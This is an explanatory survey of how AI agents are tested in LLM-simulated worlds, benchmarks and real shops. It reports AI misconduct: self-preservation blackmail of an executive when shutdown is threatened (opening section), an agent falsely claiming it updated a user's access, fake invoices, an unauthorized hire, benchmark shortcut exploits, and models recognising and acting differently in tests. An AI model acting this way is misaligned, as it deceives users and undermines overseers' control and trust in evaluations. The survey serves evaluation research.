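The Arena also pushes agents toward ruthless play. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview, the instructions threaten to shut down agents that earn too little. Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer was only part of the simulation, seemingly aware that nobody could get hurt. But it did not treat everything as allowed, since it didn't commit insurance fraud and it called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation".

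Anthropic's control runs don't distinguish a model disposed to protect its goal from one writing a plausible story, since either would leave Johnson alone if it had no motive. The runs with explicit prohibitions are more informative. Opus 4 blackmailed in 37% of runs where the instructions ruled it out, so obedience to stated rules can't explain the behavior there, though role-play still could, since characters in thrillers often break rules.

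If a model can't reliably tell fiction from reality, it matters less whether its harmful behavior is role-play. An agent that threatens a real executive because the situation resembles a thriller does the same damage as one acting to preserve itself.

One way to get better evidence is to start simulations from real events. Andon Labs also lets models run real radio stations. Petersson reports that Gemini, running one of them, played a song closely associated with Nazi marches after a listener requested it. The company then copied the station's full history up to the request and had other models continue from there in simulation, 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. In some trials, Gemini 3.5 Flash noted the song's history and the need for care but still played it.

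## Worlds and characters simulated by language models

In the Infocom games, code determines whether a theft succeeds, so Hendrycks and colleagues could attach a harm label to the relevant line of code. When a language model runs the world instead, it receives a description of the world and the agent's latest command, then writes what happens next.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe the choice as one between the reliability of code and the open-endedness of neural models. In a coded world, the same command in the same state has the same effect (or the same odds of each effect), and anyone can read the rule that produced it. But a programmer has to write every rule in advance. A language model needs only a written description and can respond to commands nobody planned for, such as pouring soup into the lock. It can also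 contradict itself. In AI Dungeon, an early game whose world existed only in a model's output, the results were inconsistent, as Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*

A compromise is to have a language model write the code. In *ByteSized32* (2023), GPT-4 wrote small games about everyday tasks, including one in which the player had to put the soil back into a hole before burying a treasure box there. Only 51% of short, three-step runs in GPT-4's games were physically accurate. GPT-4 is long out of date, though, and mistakes in a program stay in the code, where a person can find and fix them.

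### A door that the simulator forgot was locked

Suppose a language model runs the three-room world and keeps no record of the state except the transcript.

| Command | What should be true afterwards | What the simulator writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| open door | Player in kitchen; door locked | The door is locked. |
| go east | Player in garden | You are in the garden. There is a tin here, and a well. |
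| go west | Player in kitchen; door locked | You are in the kitchen. A door leads north. The garden is east. |
| go north | Player still in kitchen | You are in the cellar. There is a silver coin here. |
| take coin | Coin still in cellar | Taken. You have won. |

The agent wins in five commands, although the shortest real solution takes eight. Only the fourth reply contradicts what came before. The fifth follows from it, so a grader that checks only the ending will miss the error.

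Such errors can change a ranking as well as a score. If an agent would truly succeed in a share $p$ of runs, and the simulator turns a share $a$ of its failures into successes and a share $b$ of its successes into failures, its measured success rate is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

A careful agent that truly succeeds in 70% of its runs and never tries to walk through a locked door scores 70%. A hasty agent that truly succeeds in 50% of its runs scores 75%, because it keeps trying the locked door and the simulator wrongly lets it through in half of the runs that should have failed.

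### OccuBench: a hundred kinds of work without a coded world

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from April, uses language models to simulate workplaces for which no public test environment exists, such as emergency departments and customs offices. It defines the simulator as

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f_\theta(s_t, a_t; c)$$

where $f_\theta$ is a language model, $s_t$ the current state, $a_t$ the agent's action and $o_{t+1}$ the text the agent receives. The configuration $c$ contains the simulator's instructions, the tools the agent may call, the starting state and notes on what each part of the state means. One model therefore does the work of both the transition rules and the observation rules in the standard definition of a text world. It has to reconstruct $s_t$ from the conversation at every turn, which is where the simulator in the three-room example went wrong.

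In one task, the agent controls a delivery vehicle. It must find the right package, take it to a shopping centre and keep the battery above 15% throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged first because the battery was at 28%, and arrived with 82%. DeepSeek V3.2 set off at once and arrived with 12.5%, so it failed the task even though it delivered the package.

The same journey used 18 points of charge in one run and 15.5 in the other. The difference didn't affect either verdict, but it shows that the simulator was making up the figures. Hu and colleagues accept that their method tests whether an agent checks the right things in the right order, and they recommend using real environments when exact numbers matter.

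GPT-5.2 completed 79.6% of the 382 tasks, the most of the 15 models tested, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.3%) and Opus 4.6 (71.5%). More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 54.7% with none to 82.2% with the most. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Researchers can also make a simulated world's tools fail on purpose by adding a few lines to the simulator's instructions. Nine models averaged 67.5% when the tools worked normally, 62.6% when they returned visible errors, and 53.4% when they silently returned incomplete data. In one case, a tool returned records for only two of a building's 15 flats. Opus 4.6 noticed the gap and fetched the records again. Kimi K2.5 also tried again but got the same two records, assumed the other flats were similar, and wrongly concluded that the property met its loan conditions.

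### The same agents in a different simulator

Hu and colleagues ran eight agents with three models as the simulator. The agents averaged 67.9% when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 performed best as an agent.

In three failures, GPT-5.2 simulated the world incorrectly. In an emergency department, it invented two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them instead of the room it was supposed to free. On a helpdesk, the simulator left the only suitable specialist off the staff list. In a shop, it refused a return because the 30-day limit had passed, although the specification didn't include that check. A real shop might well have refused too, so a simulator can depart from its specification by applying accurate knowledge of the real world.

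When the simulator changed, the agents' rankings changed less than their scores. In 24 of 28 pairs of agents, the same agent scored higher with the Gemini and Qwen simulators. Even between the GPT-5.2 and Gemini simulators, the published scores give the same order for 21 pairs. Part of the fall in scores may also come from how the team built the test, since it had used only Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator when confirming that the tasks were solvable.

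### Agent-as-a-World: constraints that no one states

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the simulator much less freedom. Its framework, Agent-as-a-World, uses a text file that lists the things in the world, their states and the available actions. The file specifies what each action changes and what the agent should be told. It also gives the simulator rules that are hidden from the agent. The framework tests whether the agent respects requirements that its user never mentioned.

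In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. The phone plays different sound in each ear and has its balance set far to the right, so connecting the AirPods is not enough. The agent passes only if it meets four conditions:

- the colleague's AirPods are paired and connected;
- both earbuds play the same sound;
- the balance is near the centre;
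- the podcast is still playing through the AirPods.

A hidden rule makes the last condition harder to meet, because switching to identical sound in both ears pauses the podcast. In the published run, the agent connected the AirPods, looked up the audio settings, corrected both and pressed play.

GPT-5.2-pro did best of 16 models available around the start of 2026. It met every condition in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios and, on average, 72.7% of the conditions in each scenario. Agents often failed because they acted without looking around first. The designers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed, so these rates don't apply to everyday requests.

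Claude Opus 4.5 ran the world and was also one of the agents tested. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter argue that this gave it no advantage, since the file fixes the result of every action and the simulator has no access to the pass conditions. When they repeated identical sequences of actions, its results were 98.6% consistent. This doesn't show that the results were accurate, since a simulator that let every agent through the locked door every time would score 100%. The simulator also has some information about what the designers want, because a hidden rule in the AirPods file notes that the agent must resume playback if needed.

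### Measuring the simulator's errors

To measure how accurately a language model simulates a world, researchers need a world written in code that supplies the right answers. In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true state of a text game and a command, and asked for the next state. When the state should have changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. At that rate, a simulator would get ten such steps in a row right in fewer than 1% of attempts.

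GPT-4 predicted the direct effects of an action better than the effects that followed on their own. If the player turns on a tap above a cup, for example, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the cup then fills on its own. GPT-4's best results were 77.1% for direct effects and 49.7% for the effects that followed. A year later, *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that came close to GPT-4's overall accuracy but was still worse than GPT-4 when the state changed.

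Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested seven newer models in May on 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments. Each model received the full state and the code that the call would run. For example $i$, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{FM}_i = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_i = o_i], \qquad \mathrm{CM}_i = \mathbf{1}[\hat{s}'_i = s'_i]$$

Feedback Match (FM) is 1 if the predicted reply $\hat{o}_i$ is identical to the real one. Config Match (CM) is 1 if the predicted state $\hat{s}'_i$ is identical to the real state after the call.

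The models got the state right 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. They succeeded in 36% to 72% of cases when there was one change to make and in at most 4% when there were five. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek's accuracy on state-changing calls from 10% to 19%, but moved the accuracy of Qwen, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude by less than three percentage points.

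The models simulating the world often gave the right reply even when they got the world's state wrong. For example, one call to verify a one-time password should have changed five facts in the state. Six of the seven models wrote the correct reply, but none produced the correct state. An agent in such a world gets no warning of the error until a later command depends on an incorrect fact.

Exact matching is a harsh test, however. One of the five facts was a time taken from the computer's clock, which no model could have predicted. Such unpredictable values appear in about a quarter of the failures that involved three or more changes. The two studies also used different worlds, so the low figures don't show that simulators have got worse since GPT-4.

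Some models invented reasons to reject valid data. DeepSeek V3.2 rejected three valid wildlife sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were recorded more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected the same sightings for having invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid.

### Inferring the rules from recorded runs

A simulator may do better with explicit rules, but the original code is often unavailable. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, a system that infers rules from records of past runs. A language model compares cases in which an action worked with cases in which it failed. If "open door" failed without a key and worked with one, the model proposes that opening the door requires a key. It narrows or weakens the rule if it finds a counterexample. The system stores the rules in a "worldbook",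 along with the recorded examples that support them.

During a new run, a language model reads the worldbook and proposes a reply and a list of state changes. A separate program checks the changes against the rules and saves the accepted ones. A locked door therefore stays recorded as locked, however long the transcript becomes.

Long and colleagues had an agent play two text games, one about household tasks and one about science experiments. The agent played once in the real game and once in a simulation. They then replayed in the real game the commands it had given in the simulation.

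| Game | Simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household (ALFWorld) | Plain language model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| Household (ALFWorld) | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| Science (SciWorld) | Plain language model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| Science (SciWorld) | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In the household game, the plain simulator made the agent look slightly better than it was, yet almost none of its winning runs would have worked in the real game. In one published example, similar to the locked door, the agent typed a "put" command, which the real game doesn't support, and the plain simulator reported that the object was in place. Trace2Env correctly reported that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the "move" command. If the plain simulator accepted "put" in most runs, this mistake could account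 for much of the 3% figure.

Rules inferred from examples may matter less than the examples themselves. In a test on computer-terminal sessions, adding recorded examples to a basic description of the world raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, while adding rules alone didn't help.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Simulated people are harder to check, because no code specifies how an annoyed customer would reply. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. GPT-5.2 was the agent on the same 165 tasks whether people or language models played the customers. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with language models.

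The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to give a name, an e-mail address and an order number at once, whereas a person might only ask for help with a return. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and brief in 1%, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers were also less likely to blame the agent, and some were more likely to politely suggest another approach.

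More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and describing human habits in the prompt made one simulator less realistic overall. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests training simulators on human data instead. But the four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tried didn't close the gap in realism, apparently because they had trouble following the instructions for their role.

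*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones. Using a different model to play the customer changed agents' success rates by up to nine points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

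The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were playing a role, and someone whose own flight is at stake may behave differently. The results also may not apply to the simulated coworkers in ORGWorld and SWE-CoWork or the characters in CrucibleBench, who have different tasks and, in some cases, reasons to be unhelpful.

### Safeguards

The locked-door run shows what each of the main safeguards can catch.

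| Safeguard | Effect on the locked-door run | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store the state in ordinary code and use the model only to write the text | "Go north" fails because the door is still recorded as locked | The text may wrongly describe the door as open |
| Check each change the model proposes against written rules | The program rejects the move to the cellar | The rules may be wrong or incomplete |
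| Replay the agent's commands in a coded version of the world | The agent never reaches the coin | Often no coded version exists |
| Repeat the test with a different simulator | The agent probably fails, exposing the disagreement | Both simulators may make the same mistake |
| Have a person read some of the successful runs | The reader sees that nobody unlocked the door | Errors in the hidden state may never appear in the text |

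A failed replay is evidence against the simulator rather than the agent, because the agent might have gone back for the key if it had read that the door was still locked.

Hu and colleagues advise testers to recheck that every task is solvable after switching simulators. Zhou and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate people for broad comparisons of agents, then having real people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

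## What a score in a text world does and does not show

A faulty simulator can let an agent win without the key, but a high score can mislead even when the simulator makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent usually gets the coin in the three-room world, and a researcher concludes that it can plan ahead. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. An agent can't get the coin regularly without planning ahead.
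2. The score is high only when the agent succeeds.
3. This agent got the coin by planning ahead.
4. It would also plan ahead outside the test.

Success alone would prove that the agent had planned if the researcher could be certain that no shortcut existed. Designers can seldom rule out every shortcut, so how the agent played also matters. Small doubts add up too. Someone who is 90% sure of each of four premises, with independent doubts, should be only 66% sure that all four are true.

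### Winning without the ability

A simulated world can be easier to pass than it looks, as with τ-bench, a customer-service test introduced by Yao, Shinn and colleagues in 2024. After each conversation, a program checks whether the company's database matches the correct final version. In some of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, so the correct final version is the same as the starting one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

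Testers can catch crude shortcuts like this by first running agents that plainly lack the ability being tested, such as one that does nothing or one that picks commands at random. Clever shortcuts are harder to anticipate, and no simple baseline would have found the overpowered card that GPT-6 Astra exploited in *Earthborne Rangers*. As models improve, they find more shortcuts that the designer missed.

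*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reports that many agent benchmarks had too few holdout tasks, which designers keep back for a final check, and that some had none. It argues that this is partly why developers could build agents that took shortcuts and overfitted the published tasks. Holdout tasks expose an agent that has learned the answers to particular tasks. They don't expose a shortcut that works in every task, such as doing nothing in a test where the right response is always to refuse.

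### Three scores for one run

Suppose the designer of the three-room world awards one point for entering the garden, two for looking into the well, one for opening the tin, two for entering the cellar and four for taking the coin. A progress score counts three checkpoints: taking the key, unlocking the door and taking the coin. An all-or-nothing score requires the coin and forbids taking the neighbour's bucket. The agent takes the bucket, then does everything else right.

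| What the agent has just done | Game points | Progress score | All-or-nothing score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entered the garden, looked into the well and taken the bucket | 3 of 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Opened the tin and taken the key | 4 of 10 | 33% | 0 |
| Unlocked the door | 4 of 10 | 67% | 0 |
| Entered the cellar | 6 of 10 | 67% | 0 |
| Taken the coin | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |

The same run earns full marks on game points and on the progress score, which doesn't penalize the theft, but zero on the all-or-nothing score, which gives no credit for what the agent did right. Game points also reward visiting places, so an agent that ran out of time beside the well would have 30% of the points without having done anything useful.

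The right scoring rule depends on the claim. A progress score suits a claim about how far an agent can get through a task, and an all-or-nothing score suits a claim that it can do household tasks unsupervised. Researchers can calculate both from one log, so they rarely have to choose.

A score can also rank agents in a way that has little to do with success. In Make Me a Million-Bench, in which models start real businesses, the agents compete on profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money. The sales and losses that Andon Labs lists for each business give these results:

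| Model | Average loss per business | Sales across five businesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three. Over 77 hours, profit mostly reflects how much an agent spends, though over several years it might be a good measure of business skill.

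### Checking the records instead of the reply

An agent's own account of its work is an especially poor basis for a score. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that tests agents on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records through tools. Afterwards, a program runs $m$ checks on the records and, in 30 of the tasks, a language model also judges the final reply. If $c_i$ is 1 when check $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the result is

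$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m$$

A single failed check therefore makes $V$ zero. In one failed run, a bank employee who could only read data in an internal program asked for permission to edit it. The agent tried to grant the new permission without first removing the old one, and the tool returned an error because he already had access. The agent then told him it had updated his access.

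Such failures are easy to miss. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81% of them, the agent had ended the conversation normally and used at least one tool that changes records. A grader that checked only for these signs would have passed that 81%.

Graders can also be too strict. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because an agent might read the support ticket before the booking and still do the job correctly. ThinkingBox normally accepts any sequence that ends with the correct records.

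### Succeeding every time

One success doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k, \qquad P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers write the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts as pass^k, and the chance that it succeeds in at least one of them as pass@k. If its attempts are independent, an agent with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, 35% for ten times and 12% for twenty. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 99.999%.

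Those figures are for one task. Across many tasks, pass^k depends on how an agent's failures are distributed among them. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will pass about 12% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average success rate, but it passes 90% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

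In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but fewer than 25% of the tasks were passed in all eight of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, it would have passed only about 2% of them all eight times. It must therefore have been fairly reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

ThinkingBox gave 18 models 20 attempts at each task. These are some of the results from 2026:

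| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91%) | 128 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 (89%) | 38 (7%) |

Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. Kimi K3 would suit someone who can check each result and try again. Astra would be better for someone who has to rely on the first attempt, once they have found out which tasks it can't do.

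The counts are easier to interpret than the pass^20 figures that Li, Ko and colleagues publish. For most models, they estimate pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with one failure in 20 attempts still counts as 0.36 of a success. The figure for Opus 5 seems to count only tasks with no failures, which would slightly understate its small lead over Astra.

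Even 20 successes in a row leave an agent's true success rate uncertain, since an agent that succeeds only 86% of the time would complete all 20 attempts about 5% of the time. The attempts also vary because GPT-5.4-mini, which plays the user, words its replies differently each time. The results therefore measure how well an agent copes with varied conversations, including occasional errors by the simulated user.

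According to *Key Findings*, from a Princeton project that evaluates agents, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development while accuracy rose steadily. Some newer models may be breaking that pattern. Of the ThinkingBox tasks that each model passed at least once, Astra passed 64% every time and Opus 5 passed 60%, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Kimi K3, also from 2026, passed only 14% every time.

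### Has the model seen the game before?

An agent can win a published game by remembering it, in which case its success is little evidence that it can plan. Testers call this contamination. The simplest check is to ask the model about the game before it plays, for example what lies north of a certain room in *Zork I* or how to open a certain door. If its answers are correct and specific, they must come from training.

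Jericho allows more systematic tests because a program can follow a walkthrough and record the game's true map. A tester can show a model part of the walkthrough, ask for a route between two rooms, and repeat the question with random numbers in place of the rooms' names. A model that does much better with the real names may be recalling the map, but it may also be benefiting from names like "cellar" and "attic", which make a map easier to reason about.

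A model may know a lot about a game and still be unable to use that knowledge. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023), Tsai, Zhou and colleagues found that ChatGPT couldn't build an accurate picture of the game world by playing, or even by reading the manual. Current models are far better at this, so the same leaked information now helps them more. An early model's low score on a well-known game is therefore no evidence that the game is still a fair test.

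A newly written world prevents models from relying on memorised solutions, but only until its text or its agents' transcripts appear online. Claude Fable 5.2 could recall how demand worked in Vending-Bench because the designers had published a paper about it. Keeping a world private delays such leaks, but testers who use a closed model must still send the text to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on it.

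A new world can also be new only in its details. An agent that has read a hundred adventure games will look for a key when it finds a locked door. Relying on this knowledge is legitimate in a test of whether the agent can play adventure games, but not in a test of whether it can work out an unfamiliar world. Learn2Play Bench addresses this by using some rules that contradict common sense. Even then, a company may have trained its model on thousands of similar games.

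A new world can also make a model look weaker than it is, because a game that nobody outside the laboratory has played may contain an unfair or impossible puzzle. Researchers know that the puzzles in *Zork* can be solved, because thousands of people have finished it.

### When the harness is part of what is measured

Success can also come from the harness. In December 2025, Kapoor described an extreme case in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, so it isn't a text world. Kapoor's team had just published a score for Claude Opus 4.5 in its own harness when another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, reported that the same model did far better in Claude Code. The team confirmed this over three days, corrected some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved.

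Even without the grading errors, the two scores would have supported different claims. The first measured Opus 4.5 in one research harness, but many readers would have taken it as the limit of what the model could do. Learn2Play Bench found similar differences between coding harnesses.

If the claim is about a product, the test should include the product's harness, because customers will get the model and harness together. If the claim is that one model is better than another, both should run in the same harness, though this isn't entirely fair to a model trained for a different one. If the claim is about the most a model could do, testers should try several harnesses and report the best result.

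What a score shows also depends on what the harness contributes. A notebook is useful in almost any world, and the agent still has to decide what to write in it. An instruction to keep things away from the well, however, solves part of the three-room world for the agent. A good rule of thumb is to ask whether the harness would be equally useful, unchanged, in a world its author had never seen.

Testers can measure how much each part of a harness contributes by switching it on and off. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) do this with six video games in *lmgame-Bench*. Their harness has separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, so a tester can see whether a model fails because it misreads the screen or because it forgets what it saw. Such comparisons are less clear when an agent writes its own harness, as Astra did in *NetHack*.

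### Knowing that it is a test

A model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and chance is 0.5. Both the model and people were better at spotting tests when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed an ordinary chat.

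That study asked the models directly, so it shows that they could recognise a test, but not whether they normally think about being tested or act on it. Anthropic's blackmail experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often in the runs where it said the situation was real, but the researchers had prompted it to consider whether it was being tested.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, could compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use more cleanly because they had created the difference themselves. They trained a model to add certain labels to its code when it thought it was in a test, but not in real use. When they altered the model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests, it began to write code in a test as it would in real use. It is less certain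 that the method would work on a habit that, unlike these harmless labels, had developed by itself and that nobody knew to look for.

Recognising that it is being tested can easily change whether a model lies to a supplier, but it can't help the model solve a puzzle that is beyond it, unless the model also remembers something about that test. A good conduct score in an obviously artificial world is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good puzzle score.

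### The simulated shop and the real one

Running the same kind of task in the real world tests more directly whether simulated results carry over. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which had built the simulated Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

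The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's December report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by the end and that the business had spread to New York and London. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

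A second agent, which served as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Claudius and the chief executive sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots.

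The remaining failures mostly began with a person saying something untrue or unwise:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now. Both agents were ready to agree until someone told them about a 1958 American law against exactly this kind of deal.
- After hearing about thefts, Claudius offered the person who reported them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.
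- During a vote on a name for the chief executive, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and announced that an employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive.

Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the agent. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at over $1,000.

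Six months after the office vending machine opened, it was doing so well that it "started to become a bit boring", according to a quote in QOSHE's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Andon Labs moved on to whole shops and cafés.

Newer models became better at ordinary trading in both Vending-Bench and the office, so the simulation matched the general trend. But the office shop also got better tools and instructions, so its profits don't show how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic says that simulations like Vending-Bench "only get you so far". The original simulation left out what caused much of the trouble in the office, because its customers followed a demand formula and never asked for discounts. Vending-Bench 2 added refund demands and dishonest suppliers, but not a newsroom full of people competing to get free things.

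Real shops are imperfect tests too. Anthropic's employees knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed tricking it, which most customers would spend less time doing. Anthropic reports that the employees eventually lost interest, so some of the later profit may have come from customers being easier to deal with.

Larger businesses have exposed other weaknesses. An agent called Luna manages a real store in San Francisco. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna dismissed an employee in August 2026 who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten. A simulated shop whose staff always arrive on time would not have tested whether Luna remembered that policy. A month later, Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the store was losing money but had satisfied employees.

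### What a failure shows

A low score sets an upper limit on an agent's ability only if the agent tried and the test drew out the best it could do (researchers call this elicitation).

Poor elicitation can hide a great deal of ability. Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench was far below what it could already do, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when the harness stopped discarding its reasoning. Training can reveal still more ability, but it can also teach new ability. When Li, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with ThinkingBox's pass-or-fail results as its reward, its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. This doesn't prove that the original model could have done as well with better instructions.

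Each task also needs several attempts. Kimi K3 failed 43% of its runs in ThinkingBox, but it passed 94% of the tasks at least once. Even an agent that fails all 20 attempts at a task may have some chance of success. If its true success rate were 14%, it would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Some recorded failures aren't the agent's fault. Li, Ko and colleagues count a run as failed if the connection to the model breaks down or the test program crashes. The version of ThinkingBox described in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* reports such breakdowns separately and never counts them as failures. A model on an unreliable server could therefore score lower under the first rule than under the second.

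Lack of effort is harder to detect than a broken connection. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 each, a computer each and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and another had sent unwanted e-mails to job seekers. Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the test, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break. The experiment shows that these agents didn't earn money with these instructions, but it shows little about how much the ones that slept through much of the test could have earned.

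An agent may also hold back for good reasons. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service while running its five businesses, and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Its lack of sales could reflect caution about agreeing to contracts on someone else's behalf more than poor business sense. Testers could check this by rerunning the test with explicit permission to accept such terms.

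Without such checks, a failure shows only what an agent did in a particular harness with particular instructions. That is enough for an employer who plans to use the same harness and instructions, but not for someone who needs to rule out a dangerous capability, because another user may have a better harness, more attempts or a more persuasive prompt.
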